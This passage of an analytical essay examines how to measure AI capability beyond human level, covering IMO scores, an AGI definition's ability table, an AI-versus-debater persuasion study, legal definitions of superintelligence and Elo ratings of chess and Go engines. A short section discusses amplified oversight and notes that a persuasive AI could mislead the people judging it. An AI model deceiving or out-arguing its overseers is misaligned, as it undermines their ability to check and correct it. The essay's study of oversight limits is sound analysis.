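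The scores are still plausible. Deedy Das, a partner at the investment firm Menlo Ventures, wrote on LinkedIn that he had given the 2026 problems to four leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot AI, and that all four scored 42. The Standard's article doesn't report who graded those proofs.

If all these accounts are right, six AI systems have the same score, and the IMO cannot rank them against each other or against the seven contestants. In earlier years there was a measurable gap between AI and the best contestants. In 2024 a Google system solved four of the six problems, over two to three days, and in 2025 models from Google and OpenAI scored 35 points while five contestants scored 42. An AI that improves enormously after July 2026 will get 42 again in 2027, unless that year's problems are much harder. Measuring the improvement would require a scale that harder problems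 can extend upward.

Harder questions can't help when the task itself limits how well anyone can perform. In 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer and his colleagues at the University of Alberta proved that a game of checkers ends in a draw if neither side makes a mistake. A program that follows their proof never loses. The best people were already close to this limit. Marion Tinsley, whom many consider the greatest player ever, lost only a handful of games in more than forty years. Perfect play is superhuman, but by a small and fixed margin, so a single top level loses very little information in checkers. Chess hasn't been solved, and nobody knows exactly how far its best programs are from perfect play.

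Even in checkers, the ceiling depends on the exact task. A program that never loses can't get any better at avoiding defeat, but it may still be far from winning as many games as possible against club players. Another program that never loses might beat them more often by setting more traps.

Ordinary people can do some tasks perfectly. Any careful adult can play perfect tic-tac-toe, so no system can outperform everyone at it and reach Level 5. This affects the general column too, because an ASI has to outperform all humans on *most* tasks. If three of the ten tasks on a tester's list are like tic-tac-toe, a flawless system can be superhuman on at most seven, so no system could pass a rule that requires eight. A tester who wants to identify an ASI has to leave such tasks off the list, although they are useful for showing that a system lacks some basic human ability.

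How testers count ties can also change a system's level below the top. If everyone in the group plays tic-tac-toe perfectly, nobody scores below a perfect system, so F puts it at percentile zero. Many testers instead count half of the people who tie as beaten, which puts the system at the 50th percentile. For a perfect IMO paper, which ties with seven people, this convention raises the percentile from 98.9 to 99.5 and the level from Expert to Exceptional. The thresholds in the 2023 grid don't specify which convention to use.

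### A score that ends at a well-educated adult

*A Definition of AGI*, the 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and many co-authors, sets its top score at the level of a well-educated adult rather than the best person in the world. A system scores 100% if it matches that adult's "cognitive versatility and proficiency."

The score is based on the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human intelligence, which psychologists built from more than a century of test results by looking for groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well. Hendrycks and his co-authors take ten broad abilities from the theory, give each ten points, and divide each into narrower abilities. Mathematics, for example, has two points each for arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability and calculus. The paper describes the tasks with examples, and anyone can grade a system against them using the best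 tests available at the time.

| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
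| Total | 27 | 57 |

This ceiling is much lower than the ladder's. GPT-5 gets full marks in mathematics, though five IMO contestants outscored the best AI results from Google and OpenAI that same year. These results are consistent because the ten points cover what an educated adult can be expected to master, and the IMO requires much more. The paper does acknowledge that full marks across all ten abilities would describe a "highly proficient" person, not just anyone with a college degree.

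The cap also hides differences well before a system's total reaches 100%. Reading, writing and doing simple arithmetic quickly are worth one point each, and both models have all three. Khoja, a co-author of the definition, and Hiscott write in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (2025) that GPT-5 is much faster than people at all three. A model a thousand times faster than GPT-5 would get the same three points.

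The cap is a sensible choice for deciding whether a system is an AGI, because a system can then reach 100% only by getting full marks in all ten abilities. Without the cap, a system could average 100% by scoring 1,000% on mathematics and zero on the other nine.

Below 100%, some of that trade remains, and Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects to it. GPT-5 gets its 57% with a score of zero for storing new long-term memories, because strong mathematics and writing make up the difference. Fourati replaces the ordinary average with a family of averages:

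average with exponent *p* = ((*s*₁ᵖ + *s*₂ᵖ + … + *s*₁₀ᵖ) ÷ 10)^(1/*p*)

*s*₁ to *s*₁₀ are the ten ability scores. When *p* = 1, the formula gives their ordinary average. As *p* falls, low scores pull the result down more. At *p* = 0 the formula is undefined, but its limit is the geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the product of the scores. Fourati averages the results over all *p* from −1 to 1 and gets 24% for GPT-5 and 7% for GPT-4.

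The direction of the correction seems right, but the 24% is less reliable than it looks. A score of zero makes a geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces any zero with one millionth, which gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16%. Replacing zeros with one hundredth of full marks would give about 39%, and keeping them would give 0%. Fourati also points out that 24% is close to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract visual puzzles, where two versions scored about 10% and 18%. But percentages on unrelated scales can be close by coincidence.

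In Stevens's terms, the original scores establish that GPT-5 ranks above GPT-4 under any choice of weights, because it scores at least as high on all ten abilities. The size of its lead and its distance from 100% depend on the weights, and the paper accepts that other weights would be reasonable. If memory storage counted for 30% and the other nine abilities shared the rest equally, GPT-5 would score 44%. Giving mathematics the 30% instead would raise its score to 67%. Khoja and Hiscott describe GPT-5 as roughly halfway to AGI, which is true of its score. But there is no reason to think the second half will take the same amount of work as the first, particularly as they expect ordinary engineering to close most of the gaps but long-term memory to need a breakthrough.

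*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* praises the definition for naming its reference class precisely, but notes that it does not state whether it is enough for a system to show an ability when prompted.

In August 2026, the official page for *A Definition of AGI* still listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. In 2025, Khoja forecast a 50% chance that a publicly released model would score above 95% by the end of 2028 and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. He later wrote that newer models had made him more confident in this forecast, but he gave no scores for them. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd guesses that GPT-5.4 with software that lets it act as an agent would do better than its predecessors, especially on memory, but he doubts that it would reach 100%. He also suspects that 100% would not be enough for AGI, because some missing abilities are hard to test.

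Hendrycks and his co-authors give no scores above 100%, and they define superintelligence separately, following the philosopher Nick Bostrom, as AI that "greatly exceeds" human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. That is a higher standard than Level 5, but "greatly" has no unit, so the definition doesn't specify how far beyond 100% superintelligence begins or where a system between the two falls.

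## What the superhuman level puts together, and whether it should be divided

AlphaFold, AlphaZero and Stockfish are all at Level 5 of the 2023 ladder, but systems at that level can differ in how far they surpass the best person, how many tasks they do that well, how fast they work, how many copies can run, and how often they fail. Some tasks have no best person to surpass, because nobody can do them.

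### Differences within Level 5

Stockfish plays only chess. AlphaZero's makers used one learning method to train programs for chess, Go and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. The grid rates both as narrow and superhuman, despite this difference in breadth. The general column has the same problem, because an ASI that barely covers "most" tasks gets the same rating as one that covers them all.

The rating can also leave out speed. If testers judge only the quality of a translation, a system that takes a day per page can have the same percentile as one that takes a second.

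The number of copies also matters, but Level 5 does not account for it. Genewein and colleagues point out that a computer can copy an AI along with everything it remembers, and that the copies can pool what they learn far faster than people can by talking and writing. They estimate that the computing cost of running a given AI workload falls at least fourfold each year. If it fell fourfold each year for six years, a company that could afford one copy of a superhuman system at the start could afford about 4,000 (4⁶) at the end. The trend may not last that long, but even two years would give the company 16 copies.

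Reliability is easiest to see in long jobs. Suppose a job has 100 steps, every step must be right, and errors are independent.

| | Chance of getting one step right | Chance of getting all 100 right |
|---|---|---|
| Best person | 98% | 13% |
| System A | 99% | 37% |
| System B | 99.99% | 99% |

Both systems outperform the best person, but only System B could do the job unsupervised. In practice, people and AI systems catch some of their own mistakes, which would narrow the gap.

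Copying can also make failures worse, because identical copies share their faults. A million identical self-driving cars might each crash less often than the best driver, yet have most of their crashes on the same icy morning. Morris and colleagues suspect that self-driving cars will need to reach the superhuman level before the public accepts them as safe. But any crash rate lower than the best driver's is enough for Level 5, and that may not be the public's standard for safety.

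### Skills that no human has

Morris and colleagues list three abilities that an ASI might have and people lack: decoding thoughts, communicating with animals, and making "oracular" predictions from large amounts of data. These abilities need to be treated differently.

Prediction doesn't really belong on the list. People forecast elections and wars, and tournaments rank them by accuracy, so a system can beat the best human forecaster by a little or a lot.

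Nobody can turn a brain scan into words by looking at it. Morris and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment on this ability by Jerry Tang and colleagues at the University of Texas at Austin. Each volunteer spent about 16 hours in a scanner listening to stories, and the researchers trained a program on the scans. The program could then produce the gist of a new story from new scans, though it got many of the words wrong. Since people can't do this unaided, any decoder that does better than chance outperforms 100% of humans and is at Level 5. A decoder that recovered 95% of the words would be at the same level.

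Yet the improvement would be easy to measure, because the researchers know what story the volunteer heard and can count the words the decoder got right. So an AI can sometimes be graded even when there are no humans to compare it with. Animal communication is harder to grade because nobody knows what a whale means. Testers would have to check a translation indirectly, for example by playing a message and seeing whether the whales react as the translation predicts.

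The grid's other axis, generality, doesn't fully capture these abilities either. Morris and colleagues expect that superhuman systems may cover a broader range of tasks than systems at lower levels, because they can do things people can't. But "general" is the widest column, so a system with every human skill and a dozen others gets the same generality rating as one with only the human skills.

### Whom AlphaFold outperforms

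AlphaFold is the only Level 5 system that Morris and colleagues discuss at any length. A protein is a chain of smaller molecules called amino acids, and it folds into a shape that largely determines what it does. AlphaFold predicts this shape from the order of the amino acids. The top scientists whom Morris and colleagues rank below it could be working in very different ways.

A scientist working without a computer can't predict the full shape of a typical protein with any precision, so AlphaFold's win would be as uninformative as the brain decoder's.

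Scientists with computers have competed against AlphaFold in CASP, a contest held every two years in which teams predict protein structures that laboratories have worked out but not yet published. In 2020 AlphaFold's median score was 92.4 out of 100, on a measure of roughly how much of the chain is in the right place. When the scorers added up how far each team was above the average on every protein, AlphaFold had 244 points and the runner-up had 91. But the other teams also relied on software, so the contest mostly compared one program with other programs and the judgment of the people running them.

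Scientists can determine a protein's shape by experiment, for example by firing X-rays at a crystal of it. CASP scores predictions against these experimental results, so AlphaFold can at best match them. Its advantage is speed, since an experiment can take months or years and AlphaFold usually needs minutes or hours. By 2022 AlphaFold's public database held more than 200 million predicted structures, while laboratories had determined roughly 200,000 in about fifty years.

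"Superhuman" is a fair description of AlphaFold, but the label combines a large lead in accuracy over other software with a large lead in speed over experiments. Later writers have repeated the rating without separating the two. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, follow the 2023 paper in calling AlphaFold superhuman. They add that its "intuitive understanding of proteins" far exceeds any human's, but don't say which humans they mean or how they know the gap is so large.

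### A measured margin in persuasion

Persuasion has a much clearer human comparison. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested AI against skilled people in four experiments, with 18,978 conversations in total, and reported how far ahead the AI was. The researchers, most of them from the University of Oxford and the UK's AI Security Institute, released their first results in June 2026.

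In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it with a person or an AI, and rated it again. They weren't told which kind of partner they had, and the conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes. The researchers compared the change in their ratings with the change in a control group that had chatted with an AI about something non-political.

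| Human persuaders | Number | Shift they caused (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

All the debaters had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They picked the topics, did about eight hours of paid research, and earned more the better they did relative to the AI. In their coaching, they practised against the AI and could see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations.

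The best individual, a coached debater, shifted opinions by an estimated 9.9 points, 4.0 less than the AI. A percentile can't express this margin over the best person tested. Individual estimates are rough because the debaters had only about 20 conversations each and the statistical method pulls extreme results towards the group's average. Without that adjustment, three of the 318 individual estimates were significantly above the AI's. If everyone were as good as the AI, chance alone would produce about 16 such results, so these three are weak evidence that anyone beat it.

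The study doesn't show that AI outperforms "100% of humans". It left out experienced salespeople, negotiators and politicians, and tested only text conversations between strangers. A friend or a doctor might do much better than a debating champion.

Even with good data, the size of the margin depends on what the researchers measure. In the fourth experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, people who talked to the AI gave 21.3 pence more, and people who talked to professional canvassers gave 6.6 pence more. The AI was about three times as effective as the canvassers at raising donations, but less than twice as effective at changing policy opinions. The threefold figure is imprecise because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly be between 1.5 and 11.6 pence.

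The margin also shrank with time. When the researchers contacted participants from the first three experiments again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4. The AI's lead had shrunk from 5.6 points to 1.5, and the researchers detected no difference in donations. The AI was superhuman both times, but the smaller lead could matter a great deal to a political campaign.

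### Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence

The philosopher Nick Bostrom had already divided this region in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, nine years before the ladder. His division is by kind of advantage:

- A **speed superintelligence** can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster.
- A **collective superintelligence** consists of many smaller minds that together far outperform any existing mind or organisation across many general fields.
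- A **quality superintelligence** is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter.

Bostrom illustrates speed superintelligence with a simulated human brain that runs 10,000 times faster than a biological one. It could read a book in seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. He compares the gap between quality superintelligence and people to the gap between people and other animals. Chimpanzees would not develop a theory of gravity even if they had more time or there were more of them.

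The persuasion study comes close to testing this distinction. The AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters' averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to about the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared (estimated difference 0.0 points, 95% range −1.7 to +1.6). The number of checkable factual claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12.

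In Bostrom's terms, the AI was a speed superpersuader whose quality was roughly that of a well-coached champion. This reading is tentative because the limit changed both the length and the timing of the messages, so the experiment can't separate their effects. The researchers also disabled pasting, which kept the debaters from using prepared text and may have widened the original gap. Still, the result is more useful in practice than the label "superhuman" alone, because it suggests that capping message length and speed could remove the advantage. Such a cap probably wouldn't work on an AI whose arguments were better word for word.

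Bostrom argues that each of the three forms of superintelligence could eventually build the other two, so their long-run reach is the same. In the short run, he thinks quality would matter most, because it could solve problems that lesser minds couldn't, however fast they worked or however many worked in parallel.

Bostrom's division of superintelligence into speed, collective and quality forms is helpful for describing a system, but it isn't a scale. Speed and numbers have natural units, such as "ten times faster" or "a thousand copies". Quality, the form Bostrom considers most powerful, has no such unit.

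### The case for a single level

Morris and colleagues don't discuss dividing Level 5, but their paper suggests some reasons to keep it as a single level. The 2026 report by Genewein and colleagues adds another.

The most obvious reason to keep a single superhuman level is that the ladder is about the path to AGI, as the paper's subtitle says. A system that outperforms everyone at most tasks is past AGI by almost any definition, so dividing the level wouldn't help anyone decide whether AGI had arrived. But Morris and colleagues also want the ladder to show policymakers how risks change as systems improve, and a single superhuman level could hide those changes just as a single AGI threshold would. They warn that the first nation to build an ASI might gain a large military advantage, and the size of that advantage would surely depend on how capable the ASI was. Empty new levels wouldn't be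 a problem either, since every general level above Emerging was empty in 2023.

Another reason for keeping a single level is that percentiles can't separate two systems that have both passed the best person. Other units could still divide Level 5, such as the points of opinion and pence donated in the persuasion study. Narrow systems can be graded in such units, but the objection has force for general ones. Nobody knows how to add a 4-point lead in persuasion to a lead in protein prediction, so "Level 6 ASI" would need a common unit that doesn't exist yet.

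Perhaps the best argument for a single level is that AI abilities are uneven. Suppose a system programs far better than anyone alive but negotiates only slightly better than the best negotiator. If the superhuman level were divided, a high grade would overstate the system's negotiating ability and a low one would understate its programming ability. Genewein and colleagues expect AI abilities to stay "jagged" compared with people's.

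This argument would also rule out grading systems at Levels 2 to 4, which are uneven too, yet Morris and colleagues grade them. They propose that developers publish the mix of levels in a model's documentation, and developers could do the same above the Level 5 threshold by listing margins by task. Unevenness does seem to get worse above the human range, because percentiles stop at 100 and margins have no upper limit. That is a good reason not to give a superhuman system one overall grade, but not a reason to leave out the margins.

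Genewein and colleagues have a more modest reason for not dividing the region. They note that a system performing at expert level across a broad set of tasks would lie between their AGI and their ASI, but they don't name it because finer levels are "unnecessary for this report". They ask which technical routes might lead from AGI to ASI and what might slow progress along them, and for that they only need AGI and ASI to be far apart.

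This is reasonable, but it doesn't support a single level in general. They describe intelligence as a continuum, and their own bar for ASI, which requires outperforming large groups of experts, already divides Level 5. Other purposes might need further divisions.

### Do any decisions depend on the degree?

A finer scale is useful only if it would change what someone does, and for some decisions it wouldn't. A chess tournament bans phones because the programs on them beat every player, and it would still ban them if the programs were half as far ahead. A charity choosing between canvassers and a cheaper AI might switch to the AI whether it raised three times as much or only slightly more.

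Shah and colleagues describe Google DeepMind's approach to preventing severe harm from AGI, meaning harm that could significantly damage humanity. They focus on Level 4, "Exceptional AGI", and leave the new risks of superintelligence for later, since nobody yet knows what abilities it would have. They think those risks can wait because they expect AI to improve without large sudden jumps, which should give researchers time to see them coming.

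Shah and colleagues do cover some systems that are better than people. They assume that AI progress won't stop at human level, and they write that supervising a system becomes harder as its lead over the supervisor grows. Their main answer is *amplified oversight*, which uses AI to help people judge AI. For example, two copies of a model could point out flaws in each other's answers while a person judges. If one copy hides a subtle mistake, the other has an incentive to expose it. They think oversight can work when a system is "moderately stronger" than its overseer, "even if it would not work with superintelligence".

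This is the best evidence that degree matters. A moderately stronger system and a vastly stronger one could both be at Level 5, yet the plan is meant to cover the first and probably fails for the second. Shah and colleagues don't define "moderately", so the plan depends on a difference in ability that nobody has measured.

Dividing the superhuman level more finely wouldn't quite measure the distance that matters for oversight, which is the gap between a system and the AI-assisted people checking it. That gap matters more for some tasks than others. If an AI writes a mathematical proof in a form that a computer can check, a person can trust the result however far ahead the AI is.

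Persuasion is close to the opposite case, because a persuasive AI could mislead the person judging it. In the study by Hackenburg and colleagues, participants' sense that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to the share of false claims the partner made (a correlation of 0.05, where 1 would be a perfect match). This suggests that people may judge a persuasive AI poorly. But the participants were paid volunteers with nobody to point out the errors, which is what having two AIs criticise each other is meant to provide.

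Shah and colleagues also expect that AI systems would do much of the safety research before anyone built a superintelligence. Each generation would help make the next one safe, a process they call *bootstrapping*. This seems to require each generation to be only modestly better than the last, because otherwise the older system couldn't check the newer one. For this purpose, the useful comparison is between two AI systems, not between an AI system and people.

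### Superintelligence in statements, bills and orders

Prominent legal and political definitions of superintelligence have so far not divided it into grades, though they could do so to allow different rules for different degrees of it.

The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. It describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". This is a higher bar than Level 5, which requires only some margin on most tasks. An AI that barely beat the best person at every task would reach Level 5 but might still be legal under the ban. The statement doesn't need to grade superintelligence because a ban needs only one threshold, but somebody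 would have to decide how large a margin counts as significant.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, sets a much lower bar for performance. Its "artificial superintelligence" only has to match or exceed human performance across most domains or tasks. The system must also be able to work autonomously for long periods and have the potential to change itself in ways that could escape human control, but neither condition concerns how far it surpasses people. The bill doesn't define whose performance counts as human. If the standard is the median skilled adult, a system at Level 2 of the ladder could be a superintelligence under the bill.

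Then, on September 29, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that replaced the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in government usage, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that, for now, the new term means the same as "artificial intelligence" does in existing federal law. That definition covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people set, so a spam filter would probably count as super intelligence.

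On the same day, Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to internal controls, an internal team to check them, outside auditors and oversight by a board committee. The long extracts from the accord in IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* don't define super intelligence. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump's safety accord says it's 'super intelligence', not AI*, the commitments concern companies that develop and deploy "frontier" models, the most advanced ones. Neither account mentions stricter duties for more capable systems.

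| Definition | Whom the system must match or beat | On which tasks | By how much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 5, general column (2023) | all humans | most cognitive tasks | any margin |
| Statement on Superintelligence (2025) | all humans | essentially all cognitive tasks | "significantly" |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill (2025) | unspecified humans | most domains or tasks | matching is enough |
| Executive order (2026) | nobody | any | no requirement |

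The executive order may eventually lead to a more demanding definition. It gives the President's science and technology adviser 60 days, until late November 2026, to propose one and to assess whether it should modify, expand upon or replace the legal definition of AI. Only Congress can adopt it. The law firm Arnold & Porter advises companies to watch the process, because a broader or narrower definition could change which of their products fall under existing laws.

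## Chess and Go as measured degrees of superhuman play

Chess and Go have for decades had a unit for how far a player surpasses others, which the legal definitions of superintelligence lack. Elo ratings are estimated from game results, and the difference between two players' ratings predicts how they will score against each other. A program's rating can keep rising after it has passed the best person, as long as it has other strong programs to play.

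### The formula and how to estimate a rating

If player A has rating *R*_A and player B has rating *R*_B, then

expected score of A = 1 / (1 + 10^((*R*_B − *R*_A)/400))

A win counts as 1 point, a draw as half a point and a loss as 0. The expected score is a player's average points per game, so an expected score of 75% could mean three wins and a loss in every four games, or two wins and two draws.

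| Rating gap | Expected score of the stronger player |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 100 | 64% |
| 200 | 76% |
| 400 | 90.9% |
| 800 | 99.0% |
| 1,200 | 99.9% |

Each 400 points of rating difference multiplies the predicted ratio of the two players' scores by ten, so the ratio is 10:1 at a gap of 400 and 100:1 at 800. The Elo formula uses only the difference between the ratings, so adding 500 points to every rating doesn't change its predictions. This makes Elo an interval scale in Stevens's terms.

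Chess federations update ratings after each game or event:

new rating = old rating + *K* × (actual score − expected score)

*K* sets how fast ratings change, and FIDE, the international chess federation, uses 10 for its strongest players. A player rated 2,800 who draws with one rated 2,600 scores 0.5 instead of the predicted 0.76, so she loses 2.6 points.

Researchers who have all the results can instead search for the set of ratings that makes those results most probable. With two players, if A scores 89 points in 100 games, the rating gap is 400 × log₁₀(89/11), or 363 points. With more players, a computer finds the ratings that best fit all the results together. The same mathematics works for test questions, with each question treated as an opponent.

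A perfect score gives only a lower bound on the Elo gap between two players, because no finite gap predicts it. By the rule of three, 100 wins in 100 games show with 95% confidence that the gap is at least about 600 points. To measure a larger gap, testers need opponents of intermediate strength.

### Four versions of AlphaGo

Google DeepMind's Go programs are a good test of the method, because their makers rated several generations on one scale. In 2017 Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, introduced AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go only by playing against itself. They ran a tournament between the versions with five seconds of thinking time per move and computed these ratings:

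| Version | Notable result | Rating | Expected score against the version above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | beat the European champion Fan Hui, 2015 | 3,144 | |
| AlphaGo Lee | beat Lee Sedol 4–1, 2016 | 3,739 | 96.8% |
| AlphaGo Master | beat leading professionals 60–0 online, 2017 | 4,858 | 99.8% |
| AlphaGo Zero | beat Master 89–11, 2017 | 5,185 | 86.8% |

The last row allows a check on the 327-point gap between Zero and Master, which came from the fast tournament. That gap predicts that Zero would score about 87 in 100 games. In a separate match with two hours per player, Zero won 89 to 11. This is within the range of about 80 to 93 expected from chance, so the prediction held up well even though the programs had far more time to think.

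The paper's methods section prints the formula with the exponential function, which uses *e* (about 2.7) instead of 10, and this could mislead a reader who tries to repeat the calculation. That version would give Zero only a 69% chance of winning. But the paper also equates a 200-point gap with a 75% chance of winning, which fits base 10, and so does the match result.

The link to people is much weaker. Silver and colleagues included the matches against Fan Hui and Lee Sedol in their calculation because otherwise the ratings come out "unrealistically high due to self-play bias". A program that trains against copies of itself may become especially good at beating similar programs, and that skill may not carry over to other opponents. A 4–1 result corresponds to a gap of about 240 points, which would put Lee Sedol near 3,500 on this scale. But if the two players were equal, the program would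 still win 4–1 or 5–0 about one time in five, so that figure is very rough.

Taken at face value, the Elo formula gives Lee Sedol about one win in 2,500 games against AlphaGo Master and one in 16,000 against AlphaGo Zero. At one game a day, he would beat Master about once in seven years and Zero about once in 45. No match against a human could show which program was stronger, but 100 games between the two clearly showed that Zero was.

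A program's rating also depends on how much computation it uses. AlphaGo Zero's neural network, choosing moves without looking ahead, rated 3,055, slightly below AlphaGo Fan. With its usual search, AlphaGo Zero rated 2,130 points higher. On a scale of superhuman ability for AI systems in general, testers would have to state how much computing each system used, as they do for these programs.

### From Deep Blue to the engines of 2026

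Chess has a longer record than Go. Deep Blue beat Kasparov by 3½ points to 2½ in 1997. That score of 58% corresponds to a lead of about 60 Elo points, though six games are too few to measure the lead accurately. Chess programs, or "engines", have improved enormously since then.

In May 2023, Leela Chess Zero became the first program to pass 3,600 on the rating list kept by Swedish computer-chess testers, reaching 3,610 (*The SSDF chess engine rating list, 2023-05*, 2023). Leela is an open-source engine that learned the same way AlphaZero did. In May 2026, the volunteer group CCRL (2026) rated Stockfish 17.1 at 3,792, on a list based on nearly two million games between almost 2,800 programs.

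The best human rating has barely changed in the meantime. ChessBase's *FIDE ratings* (2026) lists Magnus Carlsen at 2,804 in December 2026, his lowest rating since November 2010, with Fabiano Caruana and Hikaru Nakamura 12 points behind.

Stockfish's rating of 3,792 is 988 points above Carlsen's 2,804, which gives Stockfish an expected score of 99.7% under the Elo formula. At that rate, Carlsen would draw about one game in 150 and lose the rest. Intermittent Conjecture (2019), a blog, treats such figures as estimates and says only that Stockfish's winning percentage is probably "somewhere in the 90s". That caution is still sensible because the two ratings come from separate pools of players.

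Players in one pool seldom meet players in the other, so almost nothing keeps the zero points of the two rating scales aligned. Even engine lists from the same group can disagree. *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* (Banks, 2026) has several, each for a different way of shuffling the pieces at the start. Stockfish 18 is rated 4,093 on one and 3,829 on another, while Dragon 3.3 is rated 3,998 and 3,734. Each engine's rating differs by 264 points between the lists, while Stockfish leads Dragon by 95 points on both. We can predict from that lead that Stockfish should score about 63% against Dragon, but we can't tell from the 4,093 alone how it would do against Carlsen.

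CCRL's blitz list gives each engine two minutes per game plus one second per move on an ordinary desktop processor, while Carlsen earned his rating in games that last for hours. An engine's rating rises when it gets better at beating other engines, but this may add little to its results against people, whom it already beat nearly every time.

### How draws squeeze the ratings

Draws are common between strong engines, and they make real differences in strength look small. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), the DeepMind team behind AlphaZero reported 100 games against Stockfish, of which AlphaZero won 28, drew 72 and lost none. That is 64 points, so a program that never lost was only 100 Elo points ahead. The effect gets stronger as draws become more frequent:

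| Draws in 100 games (the stronger program wins the rest) | Score | Rating gap |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 75% | 191 |
| 72 | 64% | 100 |
| 90 | 55% | 35 |
| 98 | 51% | 7 |

In September 2026, the top eight engines on CCRL's list for randomly shuffled starting positions were within 33 rating points of one another, so the leader's expected score against the eighth was only about 55%. Engine tournament organisers often start games from openings that favour one side, partly to reduce draws.

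Go under the usual rules has no draws, because the second player gets a bonus that includes half a point. This may be part of why AlphaGo's Elo rating could rise 1,446 points from the Lee version to Zero, while the best chess engines have similar ratings. A 200-point gap always gives the higher-rated player an expected score of about 76%, but it doesn't necessarily reflect the same improvement in skill in chess as in Go.

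### Giving away a knight

Players have long evened out unequal games with handicaps. In chess, the stronger player gives odds by starting without a piece. If testers find the handicap at which a program and a person each score 50%, they have measured the gap in pieces instead of rating points. Each game is then informative because either side might win. A hundred games between equal players estimate the rating gap to within about 70 points either way, while a hundred games in which the engine's expected score is 99.7% would probably all end the same way.

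Volunteers have trained versions of Leela for odds games. Leela Chess Zero's *Fine tuning Lc0 network for odds games* (2024) reports an unofficial match in which Leela played without a knight against the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman and won 14 games, drew two and lost two. The best earlier results at that handicap and speed were from the engine Komodo Dragon, which won three games, drew eight and lost ten in three matches against grandmasters.

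Awonder Liang was a tougher opponent. With a FIDE rating of 2,687, he was then the highest-rated player on record to accept knight odds from an engine, according to the forum thread *GM Awonder Liang vs Leela Knight Odds Rapid match*. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) reports that Liang won one game, drew seven and lost six. He did better with more time, losing six of the ten fastest games and none of the four slower ones.

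| Opponent | Leela starts without | Time per player | Leela's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenderman | knight | 15 min + 10 s per move | 15 of 18 |
| Liang | knight | 3 min + 2 s | 8 of 10 |
| Liang | knight | slower games | 1½ of 4 |
| Joel Benjamin | knight | classical (hours) | 3 of the first 7 |
| Nakamura | knight | blitz (a few minutes) | 14 of 16 |
| Nakamura | rook | 3 min + 2 s | 9½ of 14 |
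| Grandmasters in the world's top 50 | rook | mostly 3 min + 2 s | 44½ of 59 |
| 17 players in Jerusalem, average rating 2,166 | rook | 90 min + 30 s | 22 of 31 |

The Benjamin score, from a post quoted by Blass (2025) in *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match*, dates from just before the eighth and last game, so at worst Benjamin tied the match. Nakamura's results come from Kaufman's *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*. Nakamura, one of the three highest-rated people in the world, also drew a match at even faster speed in which Leela started without its queen. According to Kaufman, a grandmaster who runs the odds programs on his home computers, Nakamura was surprised to lose when he had an extra rook.

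The last two rows, from Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025), show how to turn a handicap result into a rating. Playing without a rook, Leela scored 75.4% against the top grandmasters, whose ratings averaged 2,714. By the Elo formula, that score means a lead of 195 points, so Leela performed like a player rated 2,909. In Jerusalem, where the human players had 90 minutes and Leela still moved at blitz speed, the same calculation gives 2,321. The clock alone seems to account for almost 600 points of the difference, though the Jerusalem players were young and probably stronger than their ratings.

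For slow games, the Jerusalem report estimates that a player rated about 2,400 would break even against Leela with an extra rook, and one rated about 2,600 with an extra knight. It also gives each handicap a value, with one of the pawns counting as 1, a knight about 3, a bishop 3.5, a rook 4 and a queen 8. By this measure, Leela's lead over a strong grandmaster is about a knight in slow chess and more than a rook in blitz. These are Kaufman's own estimates, and only one game in Jerusalem between Leela and a master tested the knight figure, but they are much easier to picture than a gap of 1,000 rating points.

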